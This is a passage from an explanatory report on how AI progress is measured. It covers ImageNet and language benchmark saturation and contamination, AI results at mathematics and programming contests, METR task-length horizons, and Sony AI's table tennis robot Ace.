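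A photograph may show several things but has only one official label, so each program could name five categories for each one. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five matched the label. The winning error rates below come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) for 2010, 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2017, and from the organisers' published results for the other years.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall since previous year |
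|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% |

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a deep neural network from the University of Toronto. Deep networks have many layers, each working on the output of the layer before. AlexNet's builders trained it on graphics processors. The runner-up, which used older methods, still had an error of about 26%. The organisers had replaced some of the categories since 2011, but that can't explain the improvement, because the runner-up was tested on the same categories. Rivals then switched to deep networks, and errors fell even faster in 2014 and 2015 than in 2012.

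Progress clearly accelerated two years into the contest, but there is only one earlier interval to compare, so nobody can say how fast image recognition had been improving by this measure before 2010.

Would deep learning have taken over without ImageNet? Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks it might have taken many more years. Deep learning had a bad reputation, and it took a striking result on a test everyone understood to change people's minds. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) also dates the shift from AlexNet, and cites a review by three leaders of the field who called it the catalyst. (One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, had helped build it.)

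Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits the contest and the habit of sharing data and code. He argues that other kinds of program could have produced the same jump in 2012, and would then have attracted the investment that went to deep learning. Earlier common tasks had taken face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human-level performance with older techniques. His argument about 2012 is weaker, because it relies on alternatives that researchers worked out later. But he and Wilson agree that the contest mattered.

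The ImageNet contest may have mattered as much for its data as for its ranking. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable weights, far too many to set well from the 20,000 photographs in the older dataset. If the contest had used that dataset with the same rules, the older methods would probably have stayed ahead for longer.

### Where the human figure came from

The usual figure for human error on ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues report that this annotator labelled 1,500 test images after practising on others. A second annotator, who had practised less, got 12.0% wrong. Both were wrong on only five of the 204 images they both labelled, which gives an "optimistic" human error of 2.4%.

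The human error rate of 5.1% was measured on 1,500 images, so it has a margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by a team at Microsoft, reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, the same team's winning entry later that year, which was the first to beat the human figure in the contest. The February lead of 0.16 points was far too small to show that the program was better than the annotator, let alone people in general. The Microsoft team warned that their result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects.

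The test also suits machines in some ways. It includes 120 breeds of dog, and the annotator had to keep 1,000 category names in mind, with an interface that showed thirteen examples of each. Many of the human errors came from forgetting that a category existed or from confusing similar breeds, which a dog breeder would have done less often.

The winning programs passed the less practised annotator in 2013, the more practised one in 2015 and the two combined in 2017. They took roughly four years to cross a good part of the human range, though parity with real experts remained untested.

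### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Language tests went through the same cycle faster. In April 2018 a group led from New York University released GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. It scored systems out of 100 by averaging their results on nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the 2019 paper *Human vs. Muppet*, Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman put the human baseline at 87.1. They briefly trained online workers and took a majority vote of five answers to each question.

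By July 2019 a program had scored 88.4. The builders had expected this and had released SuperGLUE that spring, with eight tasks on which people still had a large lead. One task used the pronoun puzzles of the Winograd Schema Challenge.

| Date | System | Benchmark | Score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | GLUE | 72.8 | 87.1 |
| October 2018 | BERT | GLUE | 80.5 | 87.1 |
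| July 2019 | XLNet | GLUE | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| 2019 | Builders' best BERT version | SuperGLUE | 71.5 | 89.8 |
| October 2019 | T5 | SuperGLUE | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa | SuperGLUE | 90.3 | 89.8 |

GLUE lasted about fifteen months and SuperGLUE about twenty. Probably neither caused much of the improvement. All the systems in the table learned from large amounts of ordinary text before their builders adapted them to the tasks, and researchers were already developing that approach when GLUE appeared. The benchmarks gave them a convenient way to show how well the approach worked. SuperGLUE's builders picked tasks that programs at the time did badly on, which makes later gains look a little larger than they are. Some of a program's failures are bad luck, so a new program of equal ability would probably do slightly better on tasks chosen that way.

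Simone Tedeschi and colleagues, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), criticised how such comparisons measured human performance. Programs answered the whole test set, while people often answered only a small sample, about a hundred questions for some SuperGLUE tasks. Benchmark builders also published little about who the annotators were, how much they were paid or how hard they tried. Some of the official answers were wrong, which can favour programs. A program can learn to repeat such errors from similar ones in its training data, while a careful person loses a point for answering correctly.

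The small samples alone make DeBERTa's half-point lead meaningless. A score of 90% on a hundred questions has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and averaging eight tasks with samples that small would still leave a margin of about two points. Online workers with a few minutes' training are also not the best readers available.

### Measuring saturation

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to test their models up to August 2025. On 27 of them, at least one model had scored 80% or more. Most of the other 25 were recent, with 15 dating from 2025 and 8 from 2024. Companies also tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models did well on it. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, pass on advice from Ofir Press, who helped create the programming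 benchmark SWE-bench. He suggests that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test, to leave room for improvement.

A threshold of 80% is arbitrary, however. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, instead ask whether a benchmark can still tell the leading models apart. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

standard error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

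R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

index = e^(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models, counted in standard errors. If R is near 0, the index is near 1 and the benchmark counts as saturated. If R is large, the index is near 0.

In the standard formula, m would be n, the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands and they did not want the largest ones to dominate. This choice makes an enormous difference. Take a benchmark with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth-best 0.88:

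| | Adjusted size | Raw size |
|---|---|---|
| m | 100 | 10,000 |
| Standard error | 0.044 | 0.0044 |
| R | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Index | 0.82 | about 0.000000001 |

The benchmark is highly saturated with the adjusted size but separates the two models very clearly with the raw size.

The main finding is that 29 of 60 language benchmarks, nearly half, were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. When the paper's sensitivity check used raw sizes instead of their square roots, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. Their order changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the share of benchmarks counted as highly saturated depends heavily on the square root.

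Neither version is clearly right. Using the raw size leaves out other sources of noise, such as wrong official answers and the wording of the instructions. Using the square root discards much real information. Both versions also treat two models' errors as independent, although the models answered the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. Comparing the models question by question would usually distinguish them better.

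MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, shows the problem with relying on the raw size. Its top five models scored from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92 with the adjusted size and, by the same formula, 0.14 with the raw size. Yet the best model missed only about four problems, so the test clearly had little room left to measure improvement. The index doesn't account for how close the scores are to the maximum. LiveBench, which its builders update regularly, had an index of 0.99 with its top models tied at about 79%, which left them plenty of room to improve.

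Age and test size predicted saturation most consistently in the combined analysis. The size result follows partly from how the saturation index is calculated, since a larger test set shrinks the standard error and so lowers the index for any given gap between models. The effect of age is modest. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, a trend that was not statistically significant by itself.

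The study also found no sign that keeping a test set private delays saturation, and it advises builders not to rely on privacy. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a large benefit. If 29 of the 60 are highly saturated, four picked at random will include none of those 29 about 6% of the time. By this simple count, the result would have missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance even if none of the private benchmarks had been highly saturated. Expert-written benchmarks did seem to last longer than others of similar age.

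### Real gains, overfitting and contamination

A rising score on a shared test may not mean that programs are getting better at the task. One possible cause is overfitting to the test set, which happens when researchers try many versions of a program and keep whichever scores highest. Suppose a team tries 1,000 versions, all with a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 93% on a test of 1,000 questions by luck alone, and about 91% on a test of 10,000. Similar versions make similar errors, so the effect is smaller in practice.

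Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put many of them online and reused them for years. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did."

The best evidence that programs really improved, rather than just becoming tuned to a shared test set, comes from ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing programs on it. Accuracy, counting only each program's first guess, fell by 11–14 percentage points. Overfitting should have hurt the newest programs most, since they had benefited from the most years of tuning against the old test, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the order of the programs hardly changed. The new images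 were probably a little harder. The yearly gains on ImageNet therefore seem to have been real, even if the exact error rates apply only to one set of photographs.

Language models face a more serious problem called contamination, in which test questions or close variants appear in a system's training data. ImageNet's programs trained on a known set of images, whereas language models train on much of the public web, where people post benchmark questions with their answers. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that users and researchers had exposed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 4.7 million benchmark examples. In another study they cite, GPT-4 and Claude could fill in missing parts of test questions suspiciously well. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, partly because scores increasingly reflected whether a model had trained on the relevant code. Some of its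 tests also rejected correct repairs, so the benchmark could overstate some models' ability and understate others'.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, offer some evidence that high scores do not come only from memorisation. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with each question in 24 versions that differed in wording, worked examples or formatting. Models that scored well on a dataset also answered it consistently, whereas a model that had only memorised a question should often fail when the wording changes. Average performance explained 92% of the variation in consistency. On a set of film reviews, where the models were 95–97% accurate, they gave the same answer in all 24 versions for 81–94% of the reviews. If errors had fallen at random, the figure would have been 33–54%.

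This makes it unlikely that high scores come from simply memorising exact wording, but it is weaker evidence of general ability. Some link between accuracy and consistency is expected, because a model that always gets the same 95% of questions right and the other 5% wrong is perfectly consistent. A model could also have memorised an answer well enough to recognise the question when it is reworded. The study tested only models with downloadable weights, and only on old questions in new forms.

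Deveci and Ataman point out that models often do much worse on a new benchmark for a skill they seemed to have mastered. Contamination of the old test would produce such a drop, but so would a harder new test, and benchmark designers nearly always make the new one harder. Recht's approach would separate the two explanations better. Researchers would write new questions to the old specification after a model's training had ended, test them on people to confirm they were no harder than the originals, and compare the model's scores on both sets.

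## General AI models in programming and mathematics contests

Contests written for people avoid some weaknesses of shared test sets. The organisers write new problems every year, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, and hundreds of well-prepared contestants provide a human baseline on the same problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) dates from 1959 and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) from 1970, and neither was created to challenge machines. If AI models went from mediocre to excellent at them within two or three years, the existence of the contests can't fully explain the improvement.

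### Three years at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, and graders expect a full proof, so a correct guess earns little.

In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days (Google DeepMind, 2025). In 2025, an advanced version of the company's general model, Gemini Deep Think, solved five of that year's problems in ordinary language within the students' time limit.

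OpenAI got the same score with its own general model. The model kept to the two sessions and used no internet or other tools, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), but OpenAI did not enter officially. Ammon News' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* reports that the IMO graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI found its own graders.

AI models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got full marks from the IMO's graders in 2026. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit within a time limit (The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, 2026).

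| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Time | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 2–3 days | Outside mathematicians |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Two 4.5-hour sessions | IMO |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model | 35 | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Outside graders |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | Set by organisers | IMO |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Set by organisers | IMO |

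The gold-medal cut-off in 2025 was 35, so either model would have dropped to silver by losing one point. The cut-off fell to 29 in 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). That suggests most students found the 2026 exam harder, so an easier exam probably doesn't explain the models' extra seven points. Still, seven points is the value of a single problem, and the scores come from different companies' models.

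Seven of the 666 students also got full marks in 2026, so the models tied with the best contestants. They could not have done better, because the maximum score is 42. The investor Deedy Das reported that four more models had perfect scores, though Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents had graded those proofs.

Even when a student and an AI model have the same amount of time, the student works on one idea at a time, while a company can run thousands of attempts in parallel. According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, the organisers could not confirm in 2025 how much computing power the models had used or whether people had supervised them. In 2026 the rules barred people from giving hints or choosing among a model's solutions, but Huawei and Xiaohongshu did not publish enough detail for anyone to compare their computing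 costs.

### Specialised provers and general models

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. DeepMind trained it much as it had trained AlphaZero, counting a proof that passed the check as a win. The program could therefore train on a huge number of problems without a human grader, and a false proof never earned a reward.

A general model can read the problem as students see it, without anyone translating it first. But it can write a convincing argument with a gap in it, so someone has to check the proof. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the graders found most of Gemini's solutions easy to follow. Clarity would matter much more in a long proof than in an Olympiad solution of a page or two.

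General models overtook the specialised systems within a year, but this was not a controlled comparison. DeepMind might have done much better in 2025 with an improved AlphaProof. General models have a clearer advantage in versatility, since the same kind of system can enter several contests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it did not train its systems specifically for each competition. John McCarthy's complaint about racing fruit flies applies less to a program that can also write software and answer letters.

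### From the ICPC to AtCoder

At the ICPC, teams of three university students have five hours to solve a set of programming problems. OpenAI's models solved all twelve at the 2025 finals in Baku. GPT-5 solved eleven, and an experimental model solved the hardest after nine attempts, The Decoder reported. The best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved eleven, according to AINews' *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*. Google's Gemini solved ten, including one that no human team solved, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* (2025).

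The 2026 ICPC finals have no result yet. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates as 15–20 November 2026, but the ICPC now lists the finals for 4–9 April 2027.

AI systems' results at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, improved each year from 2024 to 2026. OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal in 2024, at the 49th percentile. A year later it ranked sixth against 330 contestants, at the 98th percentile. In 2026 a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 points out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes that system, which had the same time limit, internet access and number of submissions as the students. Unlike OpenAI's entries, it was trained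 specifically for programming contests.

The Japanese company AtCoder invites about a dozen of the world's best programmers to its World Tour Finals, so its human baseline is much closer to the top of the range. The finals have an algorithm division, where programs must find exact answers efficiently, and a heuristic division, where the best answer is impractical to compute and contestants try to get as close to it as they can.

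In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the ten-hour heuristic final. OpenAI's model led for most of the contest but finished second. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the model was not yet good enough for the algorithm division.

OpenAI won both divisions in 2026. The organisers picked a heuristic problem they expected to suit people, but Psyho guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the model's score. In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved, and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300. It spent about three hours on one of the two hardest problems and solved the other even later.

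OpenAI's narrow defeat in 2025 may have added motivation before its overwhelming win in 2026, but it probably didn't determine how fast its models improved. They got better at nearly every programming task over the same period, and Borys Minaiev, who works on them, said that six months earlier they could not have solved most of the 2026 algorithm problems. OpenAI also sponsored the event, so it had some interest in a public contest it stood a good chance of winning.

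### ALE-Agent's win

Sakana AI, a smaller company based in Tokyo, built its program ALE-Agent using models that other companies had trained. ALE-Agent took first place in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 on 14 December 2025, ahead of 804 people. Sakana AI published the method, the cost and comments from the organisers.

In the four-hour contest, entrants had to plan 500 steps of production in a factory where some machines made apples and others made machines, choosing which to upgrade and when. The problem's author expected people to compare several overall strategies with a quick method, then refine the promising ones by simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a plan and keeps the improvements. It also accepts some changes that make the plan worse, though less often over time, to avoid getting stuck at the first decent solution.

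Small changes to a plan rarely helped here, because switching to a better strategy meant altering many steps at once. ALE-Agent therefore added moves that removed a large part of the plan and rebuilt it. It built its plans with a greedy method, which takes whatever looks best at each step. It also gave machines a "virtual power" value before they had started working, because a greedy planner would not otherwise invest in them.

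ALE-Agent found this by writing many programs in parallel, running them, summarising what had worked and using the summaries to write the next batch. It called GPT-5.2 2,654 times and Gemini 3 Pro 2,119 times, about twenty calls a minute in total. The attempt cost about $1,300, of which about $1,000 went on the models.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models. After reading the logs, he was impressed by the annealing method but thought people were still better at the greedy part. He attributed the win to the large number of attempts combined with the models' reasoning. Sakana AI had not yet worked out which parts of the design mattered most.

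A single first place also overstates ALE-Agent's strength. The agent had entered many of these contests, and this was its first win. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that it finished 21st in an earlier one. Its overall rating after the win would have ranked it 66th among active contestants, which is a better guide to its strength at the time and still a very good result.

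### How the models improve

Companies can make a general model better at contest problems by giving it a larger training run, by training it further on problems with checkable answers, or by letting it compute for longer on each question.

Much of the earlier progress in language models came from larger training runs, in which models with more adjustable weights learned from more text. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger runs. They credited reinforcement learning, which every major developer was by then using to improve reasoning. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10% to 25% in less than a year.

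Reinforcement learning here means practice with automatic marking. Suppose a model attempts a problem sixteen times and a program marks four attempts correct. One common method scores each correct attempt 1 and each wrong one 0, then subtracts the average, 0.25, leaving +0.75 for correct attempts and −0.25 for wrong ones. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in the correct attempts become more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

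If all sixteen attempts fail or all sixteen succeed, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The average squared value is p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct attempts. The same expression explains why an equal opponent is the best one to learn from in self-play. Developers therefore need many problems of suitable difficulty, and old programming contests supply them, along with tests for marking the answers. Ginsburg's pipeline used 22,000 problems.

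Extra computation per question helps even if the model itself stays the same. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of solving a problem, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one correct solution, and fifty give 92%. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model that misreads a problem tends to misread it every time. The system must also pick out a correct attempt, which is easier in programming, where it can run the code, than in mathematics, where it has to check its own proofs.

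Ginsburg gives a rare breakdown of these effects, using the problems from IOI 2025, where a gold medal required 438.3 points:

| System | Points |
|---|---|
| Small model before contest training | 130 |
| Small model after contest training | 291 |
| The same, with repeated attempts and corrections | 468 |
| Much larger model | 502 |

Training added 161 points and extra computation added 177, so they mattered about equally on this test. The split would probably differ if they were added in the other order, since repeated attempts help little when a model almost never gets close. The larger model led by 34 points and had about eighteen times as many weights, but its contest training included no reinforcement learning, so the lead does not isolate the effect of size.

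Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted both subjects, and both have answers that a computer can easily check. A fourth measure, in a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, showed no acceleration. However, there was too little earlier data on that measure to draw a firm conclusion.

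This suggests that checkable answers were the main cause of the progress and that contests contributed less. Contests provided practice problems and results the public could understand, and the publicity may have encouraged companies to concentrate on these subjects. But a company with the same training methods and no Olympiad to enter would probably have made most of the same progress.

### Open problems as the next test

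Once a machine gets a perfect score in a contest, that contest can't measure further improvement, and harder contest problems would soon run out too. One replacement is unsolved mathematics problems, which have no known answers for the model to have memorised and no maximum score.

General AI models moved from contests to research within months. In July 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat cited a study in which every model scored below 10% on 25 private research problems. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

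Lean has become useful again because such work is difficult to mark. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which no person could have read. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. A computer can check either version. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians care about, but that is a far smaller job than checking the proof.

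Open problems are an awkward measure of progress. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. That figure combines full solutions with partial ones, and famous problems with others that perhaps only a few people had ever tried. It is also hard to compare with a later model's score. Once OpenAI has published the solutions, a new model may have read them. If testers remove the solved problems, the remaining ones are harder, so the success rate could fall even as models improve.

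### Task length in human time

The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take on tasks that the model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to tie benchmark scores to something people could interpret.

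The calculation fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve behind the Elo rating, with the task as the opponent. Suppose h is one hour and b is 0.9. The model then has a 78% chance on a fifteen-minute task and a 22% chance on a four-hour one. To succeed 80% of the time, it would have to stick to tasks of about thirteen minutes. A horizon of one hour therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do an hour's work.

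The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and the original study found that horizons had been doubling every seven months. At that pace, they would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) instead reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but only a very large error could account for a speed-up of that size.

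Measuring how long people take to complete long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR's newest suite therefore includes tasks whose human times are estimates, which makes the scale least certain for long tasks, where the best models now are.

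The time a task takes a person is an incomplete measure of how hard it is for a model. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's curve, that would put their time horizon for this work at about three hours, roughly a ninth of the best figure on tasks with checkable answers. Success rates in OpenAI's research also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

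## Robots against athletes

A table tennis robot gets one attempt at each ball, whereas a language model can make a thousand attempts at a programming problem and submit the best one. The ball can fly faster than 20 metres a second and spin about 160 times a second, and it often reaches the other player in less than a quarter of a second. These figures come from *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) by Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, who built the robot Ace at Sony AI, Sony's research company.

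In table tennis, a fast ball moves 20 centimetres, more than the width of a racket, for each hundredth of a second of delay after the robot last measured its position. By contrast, a chess program that receives its opponent's move slightly late loses only a little time on the clock.

Practice is also slow and wears out the machine. According to *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier robot needed six hours of real play to learn to rally with one particular person. AlphaGo Zero could play about 400,000 games of Go in that time. Lighter parts make a robot faster but may not survive the practice. Ace's engineers considered plastic gears for one joint but kept steel because they doubted plastic would last.

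Developers do most of the training in simulation. Self-play works well in Go partly because the rules in the computer are exactly the rules of the game, whereas a simulated ball only roughly follows the physics of a real one. Sony AI's table tennis model overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. The team found the error only when its robot began playing stronger opponents.

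### Forty years of robot ping-pong

John Billingsley, an engineer at Portsmouth Polytechnic, had been running contests for maze-solving robot mice when the question of what should come next came up at a conference in November 1981. Billingsley (1985) recalls in *Alternative robotics* that he chose ping-pong and, to be safe, set the first heat five years ahead. The head of a British government robotics programme said the game was clearly beyond robots.

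Billingsley published his proposal for a robot table tennis competition in 1983. When entrants met in January 1985 to settle the rules, they brought two bat mechanisms and a vision system, but nothing really worked. The first contest was due later that year, although Sony AI's project page, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, dates it to 1983.

The rules of robot table tennis made it much easier than the human game. The table was 2 metres long and half a metre wide, according to *Application of Table Tennis Ball Trajectory and Rotation-Oriented Prediction Algorithm*. In 1988 a Swiss robot called Toughy beat Portsmouth's Charlie, which had cost less than $300, by 21–13. *Robots take up table tennis* (Verdon, 1988) reported that scientists thought people might be unable to beat robots within five years. *A Robot Ping-Pong Player* (1988), from Bell Laboratories, described a robot that could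 play against people.

The forecast was badly wrong. For more than three decades, table tennis robots were not very good by human standards, and mostly returned gentle shots from cooperative partners or played beginners and amateurs with modified equipment. In an account on the website Robots and Systems, the organisers of a rival robot Olympics complained that the table tennis championship had produced better ping-pong arms but little understanding of perception or learning.

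Google DeepMind's 2024 table tennis robot was the first to play full competitive matches against people it had not played before. It won 13 of 29, beating all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players but none of the advanced ones. D'Ambrosio and colleagues used a standard industrial arm on sliding rails. They started with a small set of shots from games between people, trained the robot on them in simulation, had it play people, added the new shots to the set and repeated the cycle. This kept the simulated practice close to what real opponents do. But they could not train a specialist skill for fast balls, because they had too few examples and the hardware was too limited.

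### How Ace sees the ball and hits it

Ace has nine cameras around the court that photograph the ball 200 times a second, and a computer combines their views to work out the ball's position. These cameras are too slow to measure spin, because a ball turning 160 times a second makes four-fifths of a turn between photographs, which looks the same as one-fifth of a turn backwards.

Ace measures spin with three event cameras, whose pixels report only changes in brightness, timed to the microsecond. *Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation* (Hu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) explains how the cameras work with ordinary match balls. Each camera has a telephoto lens pointed at a pair of small mirrors, which swivel to follow the ball. Because the mirrors cancel out the ball's flight, most of the remaining movement in the image comes from the printed logo rotating with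 the ball.

The software then tries possible spins. For each one, it turns every recorded change back by the rotation that the spin implies. The changes line up into a sharp picture of the logo only if the spin is right. A full search takes too long during a rally, so a neural network makes a first guess and a shorter search improves it. Each camera system can produce 750 estimates a second with a delay of 3 milliseconds. On average, the estimates differ from the slower method's by 9% in the rate of spin and 6 degrees in its axis. Ace needs three of these systems because the logo often faces away from one or two of them.

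Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports a delay of 20.2 milliseconds between light reaching Ace's cameras and its arm moving, compared with about 230 for an elite player. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 40 centimetres during Ace's delay and 4.6 metres during the player's, which is much longer than the table. People therefore have to predict fast shots from their opponent's movements, while Ace can wait to see where the ball is going.

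Mukai and colleagues found no commercially available industrial arm that was fast enough. In earlier tests with an industrial arm, air resistance on the racket sometimes overloaded the motors and triggered an emergency stop. They designed a six-jointed arm on a base that slides in two directions. It can repeat a full swing every 0.8 seconds, and the racket reaches 22 metres a second.

At that speed the racket is up to 12.8 centimetres behind its commanded position, mostly because of a delay of just under 6 milliseconds. The largest circle that fits on a racket has a radius of 7 centimetres, so a controller that ignored the delay could miss the ball. The engineers measured the delay in each joint and added it to the simulator, which then predicted the racket's position to within about half a millimetre on average, so the controller could learn in simulation to send its commands early.

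Ace's controller is a neural network that learned by reinforcement learning, starting from recorded human shots. In training, a second network, the critic, estimated how well each action was likely to turn out. The critic received the exact position and spin of the simulated ball, while the controller received only imperfect measurements like those it would get on a real court. The controller learned from the critic's better-informed estimates to make good use of imperfect data. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, had not expected this to work on a physical robot.

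### Results against elite players and professionals

In April 2025 Ace played five elite players, each with more than ten years' experience and about twenty hours of training a week, and two professionals. It beat three of the elite players and lost to both professionals, though it took one game from them, as Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports. Ace won 16 points directly from its serves against the elite players, who together won eight from theirs. In December it beat one of two professionals, according to Sony AI (2026).

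Ace played eight professionals in best-of-three matches between February and April 2026. The results below come from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). The rankings are each player's career best, and some players are no longer ranked.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takako Nagao | Women's 195 | 3 of 3 | No |
| Maki Shiomi | Women's 32 | 5 of 6 | No |
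| Daito Ono | Men's 296 | 0 of 3 | No |
| Shunsuke Okano | Men's 179 | 2 of 2 | No |
| Miyuu Kihara | Women's 13 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Tonin Ryuzaki | Men's 99 | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Fumiya Igarashi | Men's 211 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Miu Hirano | Women's 5 | 2 of 2 | Yes |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches and beat seven of the eight players at least once, though Mukai and colleagues count eight of nine. Five of the nine sessions had no external umpires, but this probably made little difference, since Ace won 7 of 10 matches with external umpires and 10 of 14 without.

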